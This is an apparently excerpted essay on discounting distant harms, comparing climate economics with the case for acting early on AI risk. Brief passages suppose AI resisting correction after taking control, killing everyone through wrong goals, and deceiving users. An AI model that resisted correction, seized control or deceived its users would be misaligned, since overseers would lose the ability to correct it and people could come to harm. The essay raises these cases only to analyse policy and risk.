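Money spent on preventing a distant harm could be invested instead. In the Cato Institute's example, $10 trillion invested at 3% would grow to about $190 trillion in a century, more than enough to pay for the $100 trillion of damage. At 2%, it would grow to only about $70 trillion. Economists who reason this way take the discount rate from market returns rather than choosing δ and η on ethical grounds.

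In an ideal economy the two approaches would give the same answer. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, describes the Ramsey discount rate as a hurdle that an investment's return has to clear. While returns are above the hurdle, people can improve matters by saving more, and they should do so until returns fall to meet it. Real economies are not at that point, partly because polluters don't pay for the damage they do. Greaves explains that a government can then use the Ramsey rate to judge whether a climate project is better than consuming the money now, and the market return to judge whether some other investment would be better still.

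The investment argument also depends on someone investing the money and passing on the proceeds. A government that turns down a climate project seldom puts the savings into a fund for the people of 2126. Even if one tried, no safe asset lasts that long, as the IPCC pointed out in 2014, and later governments could spend the money on something else.

Nordhaus's second reason for using market rates was that ordinary people's saving and borrowing already showed how they weighed the future. He accused Stern of instead taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". But Stern was writing to persuade voters and politicians, which is a normal part of democracy. Saving also mostly shows how people weigh their own later years, and people not yet born cannot take part in the market. The poor have little to save, and counting their preferences might push the rate up, because they need money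 sooner.

Kelleher thinks philosophers have overlooked a better argument for market rates. Some economists look for bargains that would leave nobody worse off, rather than trying to rank outcomes from best to worst. Suppose people alive now have the right to pollute, and people in the future could pay them to stop. A person deciding whether to accept such a payment would use the interest rate to compare money now with money later, so the rate belongs in the calculation. But the relevant interest rates are those of an economy in which such bargains had already taken place, and today's may be different. Giving polluters the right to pollute is also an ethical choice, and giving future people a right to a stable climate would lead to a different bargain.

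### Does later wellbeing count for less?

Pure time preference (δ) is the most disputed part of the Ramsey rule. At a δ of 1.5% a year, a person's wellbeing in 50 years counts for about half as much as ours, and in 300 years for about 1%, even if that person is no richer than we are. Ramsey called this discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. But elsewhere he wrote that he saw the world in perspective, in time as well as space, and that the eventual end of all life had a present value of "almost nothing".

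The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to imagine that they could prevent either a small catastrophe in 100 years or a much larger one in 200 years, at the same cost. With a δ of 1.5%, a government would save 1,000 people from the earlier catastrophe rather than 4,000 from the later one, though all of them are strangers who have not been born. Few people would accept the same reasoning about distance in space. An American donor who could prevent two cases of malaria in Ethiopia or one in Belize would not choose Belize because it is closer.

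Tyler Cowen, who later asked for a model of AI risk, argued against pure time preference with Parfit in 1992. Greaves describes one of Cowen's arguments using Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. If she would be slightly happier in the next century and nobody else would be affected, it seems better for her to live then. But a positive δ gives her later life less weight, so that outcome counts as worse even though it is better for Sarah and worse for nobody.

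A positive δ also creates problems when people look back. If the same discounting applied to the past, a death in 1800 would be far worse than a death today, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people can make decisions that they know they will regret. Greaves imagines Ben, who cuts the value of a doughnut by 60% for each day he has to wait but does not discount past doughnuts. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, even though he knows that by Wednesday he will wish he had chosen two.

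Defenders of pure time preference reply that it is permissible to care more about people who are close to us. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that morality allows this, and Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn made a similar point against Stern, comparing it to parents who put their own children first. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen extended the idea to whole generations, since the next generation will be our children and each one after that will be less closely related to us. He acknowledges that what matters on this view is how closely people are related to us, which the number of years between us measures only roughly. Parfit and Cowen had already pointed out that someone can believe later wellbeing is just as valuable without believing that she must always maximize wellbeing.

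Arrow's more practical objection was that a δ of zero would require people to save too much. A dollar invested today can do more good later because investments grow, and with many generations still to come, there is nearly always a reason to save more. Arrow calculated that under plausible assumptions, people would have to save over two-thirds of their income for descendants who would be richer than they are. This is a good reason to reject some combinations of assumptions, but not necessarily a δ of zero, because raising η or expecting more technical progress also lowers the saving required. A government could also decide directly how much people alive today should sacrifice, then use those resources where they would prevent the most harm, whether in 100 years or 200.

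Some economists defend a positive δ on mathematical grounds. If the future is infinite and every generation counts equally, total wellbeing may also be infinite, and two policies with infinite totals are hard to compare. Any positive δ, however tiny, solves this problem, as the economist Partha Dasgupta has pointed out, so the problem is no reason to choose 1.5% over a smaller rate.

Beard and Kaczmarek offer a different defence, based on fairness. Each generation can help later ones but not earlier ones, and later generations will probably have more to give. They argue that it would be unfair to ask even today's billionaires to relieve poverty in the distant future when much richer people will be alive to do it. However, this argument depends on later people being richer, so it would no longer apply if growth stopped. It also works badly for climate change, because much of the damage will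 be permanent by the time those richer people are born.

The case against pure time preference seems stronger. The best arguments for it show that people today should not have to give up everything for the future, but not that a death matters less merely because it happens later.

### The future may not arrive

Stern agreed with Ramsey that the date of a harm doesn't matter in itself. His δ of 0.1% was an allowance for the chance that humanity dies out for some reason other than climate change, in which case nobody would be alive to benefit from lower emissions. Over a century, this gives a chance of survival of

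0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

That means humanity has about a 9.5% chance of extinction. This figure was an assumption. If it were accurate, the average person would be more likely to die in the extinction of humanity than in a car crash.

Beard and Kaczmarek stress that the allowance should include only risks that the policy itself leaves unchanged. It makes sense to value a sea wall a little less because a pandemic might kill everyone who would have lived behind it. But if a policy makes extinction less likely, that reduction in risk should count in full.

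If the risk stays constant, it greatly reduces the value of the distant future. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about one chance in 150 of lasting 5,000 years, and less than one in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. The philosopher David Thorstad has used this kind of reasoning against *longtermism*, the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter most. Suppose that every century has the same value and the same chance x of bringing extinction. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to enjoy 1/x centuries in all, including this one. Removing all the risk from this century raises the chance of getting through it by x. The gain is therefore

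x × (1/x) = 1

Making humanity completely safe for a hundred years is worth only one century of human life, whatever the risk is. That is a lot, since a century includes billions of lives, but it is far less than the millions of centuries longtermists often have in mind.

The result depends on the risk staying the same forever, which Thorstad's critics doubt. An asteroid could strike in any century, but humanity might face some other dangers only once, such as the arrival of AI more capable than people. Some suspected dangers may turn out not to exist. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years is 37%. Someone who finds the two figures equally believable should average the two chances of survival, which gives about 18%, or around 4,000 times the chance under Stern's figure alone.

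Thorstad replies that the total risk would have to fall very low and stay there, so removing one danger, or suppressing all of them for a while, is not enough. If there were a 5% chance of this, and humanity then lasted another million years, that would add 50,000 years to the expected future. At Stern's constant rate, the expected future is 1,000 years. The 5% would be a guess, and Thorstad can reasonably ask what supports it. But the argument that extinction risk makes the distant future nearly worthless also needs a guess, because nobody has evidence that the annual risk will still be one in a thousand in the year 7000.

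Extinction is also the only disaster that justifies this kind of discounting. If a nuclear war left survivors, a hotter climate could harm their descendants, and that harm would still count.

### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

Weitzman found that someone who is unsure about the discount rate should use a lower rate for the distant future. Suppose that Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5.5% are equally likely to be right. A $1 trillion harm in 100 years would be worth $249 billion today at Stern's rate and $4.7 billion at Nordhaus's. Weitzman argued for averaging these present values, much as the survival chances were averaged above. The average is about $127 billion, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.1%. Averaging the two rates instead would give 3.45% and a present value of about $34 billion.

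| Years until the harm | Single rate that gives the average present value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 2.1% |
| 200 | 1.8% |
| 500 | 1.5% |

The effective discount rate falls over time because the higher rate soon reduces the harm's present value to almost nothing. After a century or two, nearly all of the average present value comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

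The economist Christian Gollier showed that an equally simple calculation gives the opposite result. If $1 invested today has an even chance of growing at either rate for 100 years, it will be worth either $4 or $211. The average is $108, which corresponds to a rate of 4.8%, and this rate rises as the period gets longer. The puzzle arises because neither method accounts for how much good a dollar will do for people in each case. According to Greaves, economists who have taken this into account mostly agree that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though they don't agree on why or exactly when it holds.

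Governments have adopted falling discount rates. Britain's 2003 guidance lowered the rate in steps to 1% for effects more than 300 years away, and a French report in 2005 recommended 2% for anything beyond 30 years. Stern's 1.4% is closer to these long-term rates than to the 4–6% that economists often use for short projects. However, a falling rate can lead a government to reverse its plans as a distant date gets closer and the higher rate applies.

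The case for averaging is less clear when the disagreement is ethical. Weitzman applied his method to the opinions of 2,160 economists, whose answers mixed forecasts of growth with views about what we owe to later generations. More data could eventually resolve the disagreement about growth, but not the ethical one.

Specialists disagree less about the overall discount rate than about its components. In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues surveyed 197 economists and 29 philosophers who had published on the subject, asking about effects at least 100 years away. The median economist recommended a rate of 2% and the median philosopher 2.4%. The median rate of pure time preference was 0.5% among economists and zero among philosophers, and those who favored a positive rate most often cited the risk of extinction. An overall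 rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of the economists and to all but one of the philosophers who answered.

Only about half of the philosophers gave any numbers, so "all but one" describes a small group. Only about a fifth of each group recommended the rate that the Ramsey rule gives for their own δ, η and g. Still, few respondents would accept a rate above 5% for effects a century away, so it is hard to present Nordhaus's 5.5% as the ordinary professional view.

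### The rate in American policy

In the United States, the discount rate affects regulation mainly through the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. Federal agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to cost-benefit analysis for agencies, sets the rules for discounting.

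Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, agencies used discount rates of 3% and 7%, according to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. The 3% came from the average inflation-adjusted return on ten-year government bonds over the previous three decades, and the 7% from the return on private investment. By 2023 bond returns had averaged closer to 2%. Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the Biden administration proposed a default rate of 1.7% that April and settled on 2% in November.

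| Rate | Who used or recommended it | Present value of a $1 trillion harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Stern | $249 billion |
| 2% | Circular A-4 of 2023; the median economist surveyed | $138 billion |
| 3% | Circular A-4 of 2003, lower rate | $52 billion |
| 5.5% | Nordhaus | $4.7 billion |
| 7% | Circular A-4 of 2003, higher rate | $1.2 billion |

The social cost of carbon has swung just as widely. The Obama administration put it at $42 a tonne for 2020, and the first Trump administration put it at $7 or less. The Biden administration raised it to $51 in 2021, using a discount rate of 3%, and to $190 in 2023, using 2%. The Cato Institute attributes the swings largely to the discount rate, which does explain most of the rise to $190, although the Biden administration also adopted a newer model. The estimate fell to $7 mainly because the Trump administration counted only damage inside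 the United States. Raising the rate from 3% to 7% then cut it to about $1.

President Trump withdrew the official estimates on 20 January 2025. On 12 February the White House rescinded the 2023 circular and brought back the 2003 one. The White House list of memoranda showed no replacement as of July 2026, so the 2003 circular's rates of 3% and 7% still appear to be standard in late 2026. The Office of Management and Budget also publishes discount rates for 2026 based on current interest rates, but these do not apply to regulations.

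The discount rates now hardly matter for climate damage, because agencies have been told not to put a dollar value on the effects of greenhouse gases. Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House regulatory office, gave that instruction in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (May 2025). Agencies must use the 2003 rates if a law requires a dollar value, but Clark expected such cases to be "few to none". He argued that the figures were too uncertain and would mislead the public when set beside more concrete costs. He listed eight uncertainties, including the discount rate and whether emissions are changing the climate at all.

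Clark is right that the discount rate is disputed, but the IPCC considers human influence on the climate unequivocal. Leaving out a dollar figure for the climate damage a regulation prevents still involves a judgment about that damage. When only the regulation's costs appear in dollars, officials can easily treat the damage as zero, a value that no discount rate in the table produces.

The government has treated distant harms very differently in other policies. The EPA's radiation limit for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain is about seven times looser after the first 10,000 years, and then stays constant. A discount rate of 3% divides the weight given to a harm by about seven in only 66 years.

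## Is distance in time a reason to leave AI risk for later?

In March 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng was more concerned about robots taking people's jobs. In an earlier interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he saw no "realistic path" from the AI of the time to the disasters Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning about.

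The Mars comparison implies that the danger is far off and that nobody can usefully prepare for it yet. Ng told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that AI might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did, but software doesn't need to be sentient to do great harm. His point about preparation is harder to answer. He wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity* that people haven't even landed on Mars.

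The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on stopping it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he also rejected Ng's Mars analogy, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending heavily to make AI more capable. A closer comparison, he argued, would be a plan to move everyone there without working out what they would breathe.

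In another of Russell's stories, retold by TIME, an alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. It gets an automatic reply saying humanity is out of the office.

Both stories show that distance in time alone is a poor reason to do nothing. But in both, everyone already knows that something is coming, which is what Ng disputed about AI.

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked other researchers when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About two-thirds said more than 25 years away. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out that Russell had answered "more than 25 years." They added that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore climate change. They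 were right about that, since most of the damage governments had in mind when they signed the climate convention in 1992 was more than 25 years off.

### How long does preparation take?

Russell argues that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the harm will come. If the harm will arrive in T years and preparation takes L years, the latest safe time to start is T − L years from now. For the 2069 asteroid, T is 43, so people can wait another 33 years if a deflection mission takes 10 years to prepare, but should have started 7 years ago if it takes 50.

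Nobody knows when a dangerous AI system will arrive or how long it will take to prepare for one, which strengthens the case for starting early. Suppose such a system is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, and preparation takes 20 years. People who start now have a 75% chance of being ready in time. If they wait 10 years, the chance falls to 50%, even though the average arrival time is 30 years from now.

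Preparations for past risks have been slow. Thirteen years passed between the first paper linking CFCs to ozone loss and the Montreal Protocol, and that was one of the quicker successes. An AI treaty that took as long, starting today, would be ready in 2039.

The main objection is that early work may be wasted. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion of Ng's views, noted that Ng had chosen a problem that would be absurd to work on now, because several other things have to happen first. According to the same discussion, Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, thought people should talk about the danger but not act on it yet. Engineers planning to deflect an asteroid know how orbits work, but in 2016 few people expected the most capable AI systems of the next decade to be language models, so it was hard to know what to prepare for.

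Early work on AI safety has a mixed record. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour, and companies later used it to make chatbots follow instructions. Also in 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, began a new research programme on alignment. In 2020 it announced that the programme had largely failed.

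Distance in time is a weak reason to delay research, because the money lost if the research fails is small compared with the harm it was meant to prevent. It is a stronger reason to delay detailed rules, because a law written in 2016 for the systems of 2016 would be nearly useless now. The case for starting early is strongest for work that is cheap, takes a long time and doesn't depend much on how the technology develops, such as training experts and setting up ways to measure what AI systems can do.

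Dafoe and Russell also warn against trusting experts who say a technology is far away. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But they chose this example with hindsight. Since the 1950s, physicists have been hoping for practical fusion power within a few decades, and it still hasn't arrived.

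*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that global priorities have to be urgent as well as important. It responds to a public statement that year in which AI researchers and executives called for reducing the risk of extinction. It says that if the signatories think existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres at once. But someone can reasonably believe that only later systems will be that dangerous and that preparing for them will take years, which is a reason to start work now but not to shut anything down.

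### When forecasters expect it

Some forecasters now expect major changes within a few years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group later reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

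Other forecasts are for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists dates from 2027 to 2047, including 2032 from the forecasting site Metaculus. The latest date comes from a large survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in spring 2026, gave a median of 2050 for AI that is better than nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical job, on the condition that such AI arrives before 2100.

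These forecasts are for different milestones, and none is a forecast of disaster. A company could replace its programmers in 2028 without any loss of control. Kokotajlo's median also moved by more than a year in one quarter, which is a good reason not to plan around one date. Still, almost all the dates fall within 25 years, and discounting matters much less over that period than it does for climate change.

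| Years until the harm | Weight at 1.4% (Stern) | Weight at 5.5% (Nordhaus) | Stern's weight divided by Nordhaus's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 1.5 |
| 25 | 71% | 26% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% | 53 |

Even at a 7% discount rate, the higher rate that American agencies use, a harm in 2050 keeps about a fifth of its weight. That reduction is smaller than the disagreement in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the typical AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times higher than the typical superforecaster did. Someone who thinks governments should ignore AI risk therefore cannot rely on discounting, and needs to argue that the harm is very unlikely or that nothing useful can be done about it.

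The date also affects which preparations are worth making. If the most worrying systems arrive in 2028, a new treaty will come too late, and only existing laws and companies' own safeguards can help. If they arrive in 2050, there is time for treaties and for research that may take a decade to produce results.

### What would it be worth spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates what it would be worth paying to avoid a danger 10 to 20 years away. He begins with the $10 million at which American agencies typically value preventing one death. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. Spread over those 10 to 20 years, that comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year. This would be the value of removing the whole risk, so Jones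 then adjusts for how much of it the spending could remove.

Jones compares this with COVID, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping so much that the country lost nearly 4% of a year's output. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so he suggests a similar effort could be worthwhile. He acknowledges there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The evidence also differs, because doctors could count COVID deaths within weeks, whereas the 1% risk from AI is an assumption.

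Jones's baseline case assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone ten years from now, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values. The chance of extinction ranged evenly from zero to 2%, and the share of that risk that spending could remove ranged from none to all. Without counting future generations, spending at least 1% of output a year was best in 65.1% of the runs. When he added some concern for one future generation, the figure rose to 84.2%.

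The 65.1% is not the probability that such spending would be justified. It is the share of runs in which the spending paid off, given the ranges Jones chose, and in another 33.1% of runs the best policy was to spend nothing. That happens when the product of three numbers is below 1: the effectiveness of spending, the years available, and the value of the lives at stake in the removable part of the risk. In the baseline case, Jones measures that last value as 60% of a year's output, which gives

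0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

If the chance of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and even the first dollar would do less good than it cost. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance at 0.38% by 2100. Even if half of that risk fell within the next decade, optimal spending under Jones's baseline would be zero.

The model shows that someone who accepts a 1% risk has reason to support large spending even if they don't care about the distant future. But it doesn't establish whether the risk is 1% or a tenth of that.

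In Jones's model, moving the danger further away lowers the best yearly spending but raises the total. If the danger is 5 years away, the best policy is to spend 16.9% of output a year to reduce it, or about 85% of one year's output in total. If it is 20 years away, the best policy is to spend 10.2% a year, or about two years' output in total. The total is higher because the spending has more time to take effect. However, Jones assumes that spending begins at once and stays level, so his model can't be used to test whether it would be better to wait and spend more later.

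Another assumption in the model is that the money could be spent usefully. One per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year, while Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about $50 million was spent in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) suggested spending $100 billion a year. There may not be enough trained researchers to use even that amount well, at least at first.

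### Why growth discounts money but not lives

If AI makes the economy grow faster, the Ramsey rule gives a higher discount rate, which seems to be another reason to leave AI risk for later. With Nordhaus's values, raising growth from 2% to 10% a year would raise the discount rate from 5.5% to 21.5%. A dollar of damage ten years from now would then count as 14 cents today instead of 59.

Discounting for economic growth works for damaged buildings but not for deaths. After ten years of 10% growth, people would be 2.6 times as rich, and an extra dollar would do them about a seventh as much good. A year of life would be worth at least as much to them as it is now, so they would give up about seven times as many dollars to keep it. An agency that counts a death as a $10 million loss today would then count it as a loss of about $67 million. This increase cancels the part of the discount rate that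 comes from growth, leaving only pure time preference. If the value of a life rises only in proportion to income, as the US Department of Transportation assumes, it would reach $26 million and cancel only some of the discounting for growth.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a government should accept in return for very fast growth. They imagine a planner who can avoid the risk and have the economy grow by 1.75% a year, or build an AI that takes over the main decisions and makes the economy grow by 30% a year. The AI may turn out to have the wrong goals, in which case it kills everyone immediately. With a discount rate of 3% and what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, the planner should build it only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table and conclusions support 0.28%.)

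The 3% discount rate applies to wellbeing itself, and is twice the pure time preference that Nordhaus used against Stern. The low threshold therefore comes from the value for risk aversion, not from giving the distant future a lot of weight. Risk aversion plays the same role here as η in the Ramsey rule.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk at 1% discounting | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
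| 1 | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

When risk aversion is above 1, there is a limit to how much wellbeing money can provide. If people are already close to that limit, even enormous wealth adds little, while extinction takes away nearly everything. When risk aversion is 1, there is no limit, and the planner will accept an almost even chance of human extinction in exchange for enough wealth.

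The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, so how close people are to the ceiling depends on what that minimum is. The published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which would mean someone could live on a dollar a year. If survival costs $1,000 a year, the multiple is 47, and the same formula gives a threshold of about 9% instead of 0.28%. The exact threshold therefore deserves little trust, but even 9% is lower than the 10–25% chance of disaster that several leaders of AI companies have given, according to Growiec and Prettner.

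In his talk, Jones summarised an earlier model he used to study a similar question, with growth of 10% a year. In that model, people with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a 33% chance that AI kills everyone, while people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 would accept 2% or less. If AI also halved the death rate by curing diseases, even the most cautious would accept about 25%.

The last result follows from treating extinction as many individual deaths, though it sounds absurd. Someone who expects to live 40 more years could expect 80 if her yearly chance of dying were cut in half. Even if she had to accept a 25% chance of dying at once to get that lower risk, she could still expect 60 years on average, more than the original 40. As Jones puts it, each person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters.

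Many people would reject that last step. If a quarter of humanity dies, the survivors can have children and rebuild, but nobody can after extinction. Growiec and Prettner cite research suggesting that evolution should have made people more averse to a risk that everyone shares than to one that strikes individuals separately. The bargain is also much better for an 80-year-old than for her grandchildren, who might get the same cures from a safer system ten years later.

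### Waiting to learn

Waiting can be worthwhile if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of $100 billion and a 10% chance of causing a loss of $500 billion that nobody can undo. Releasing it now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = $40 billion

If five years of testing would show for certain whether the system is safe, a government could wait and allow the release only if it is. Waiting would then be worth about $69 billion, even with the gain discounted at 5.5% a year. The extra $29 billion is the *option value* of keeping the choice open.

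The result depends on the loss being permanent. If the government could withdraw a bad system after a loss of only $50 billion, releasing it now would be worth $85 billion and waiting would be a mistake. The result also depends on the testing being informative. If nobody learned anything in the five years, the government would face the same gamble later, worth only $31 billion today. Jones cites a more general result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying a transformative technology can be best when the harm it does is irreversible.

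Critics of regulation want governments to wait until they know enough to write good rules, and critics of the AI companies want them to wait until they know enough to build safe systems. A government can usually repeal a bad rule, though Europe's experience with GM crops shows that this can take decades. It is much harder to withdraw a system that millions of people rely on, or one whose files anyone can download. When it isn't clear which side should wait, it makes sense to delay the choice that would be harder to undo.

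People may learn some things about AI risk too late to act on them. Growiec and Prettner argue that alignment has to work on the first critical try, because an AI that has taken control would not let people correct it. If they are right, watching weaker systems helps only to the extent that stronger ones behave the same way.

Delaying AI also means losing lives it could have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could halve that number, as in Jones's example, each year of delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, equal to about 0.4% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, a one-year delay would be justified if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Counting years of life instead of deaths would lower the threshold, since most people who die in any year are old, and counting future generations would lower it further. But a delay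 might not reduce the risk at all if nobody used it to make AI safer.

### Do future dangers distract from present ones?

Ng also told Stanford's business school that talk of killer robots was being used to cover up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argued more broadly that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also said this image lets a narrow group of executives and engineers dominate the debate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* similarly argued that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people whom AI is already harming.

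*Nature*'s prediction about regulation has not held up well. California and New York have since passed laws aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from AI. Investment in AI has soared, as the editors feared, but the hope of profit would explain that even without talk of extinction.

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) that the editors had overlooked a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He objects that *Nature* dismissed the warnings of leading researchers without the expertise to show that they were wrong, though he doesn't claim to know that AI threatens humanity.

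Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, but their managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price suggests that the acceptable risk for AI should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he estimates at about 1 in 10 million.

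Price is right that a severe danger deserves attention even when it is unlikely. But no amount of testing could show that a new kind of AI meets his aviation standard, a less than 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe. Airlines know their accident rate because they make tens of millions of flights a year. If people had to meet that standard before setting aside a worry about extinction, they could never do so. His low probability threshold suits steps that take few resources, such as investigating a danger, but steps that take more are worthwhile only at a higher probability.

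Price also asks why people can't care about both kinds of risk. He acknowledges that time and money are limited, but points out that decisions made now can restrict what is possible later. Brauner and Chan likewise argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. For example, a rule that lets outsiders inspect a model could help them find both discrimination against job applicants and signs that the model deceives its users.

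In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for such distraction in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

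This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both, but weaker evidence about *Nature*'s charge, which was partly about governments and companies. Readers can worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else, but legislatures have limited time to debate AI and research funders have limited money. To test whether these institutions are being distracted, researchers would have to look at budgets and legislative agendas instead of survey answers.

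## Why are the two risks talked about so differently?

Whether people fear AI more than climate change depends on how pollsters ask. When YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 Americans a list of disasters and asked which were "the most likely to cause human extinction", twice as many chose climate change as AI. The gap was wider when Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked people in Britain to name three causes without a list. But AI ranked above climate change in Chapman University's annual survey of what Americans fear, *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

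| Survey | Question | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years | 58% | 9% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Choose up to three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list | 34% | 16% |
| Chapman University, US, 2025 | Afraid or very afraid of climate change affecting where I live, or of AI replacing people in the workforce | 41.5% | 49.2% |

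The two Chapman items can't be fairly compared, because one is about the respondent's own area and the other is about the whole workforce. In 2026 Chapman added questions about AI harming politics and the economy, and found that 51.9% of respondents were frightened of the first and 49.7% of the second. Both fears ranked above climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Chapman did the interviews in April, three months before the Hugging Face breach.

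Wording matters just as much when pollsters ask about AI alone. In October 2025, 53% of American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The following summer, 27% of the 3,008 registered voters polled for The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) thought extinction likely. In September, after a burst of headlines about extinction, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. People can be concerned about something they think very unlikely, so the 73% doesn't mean that most Americans expect extinction.

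Neither worry has much influence on how people vote. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all those polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. More than half of Americans call climate change a very or moderately big problem, yet it was in the background of the 2026 election campaign, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

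### Dread and distance

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first. Experts put it 20th, because they judged mainly by how many people each activity killed in a year. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic reported that two qualities accounted for much of the difference in how ordinary people saw one hazard compared with another. One was *dread*, which people feel about dangers they can't control, didn't choose and think could kill many at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which applies to dangers that are new, hard to see, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

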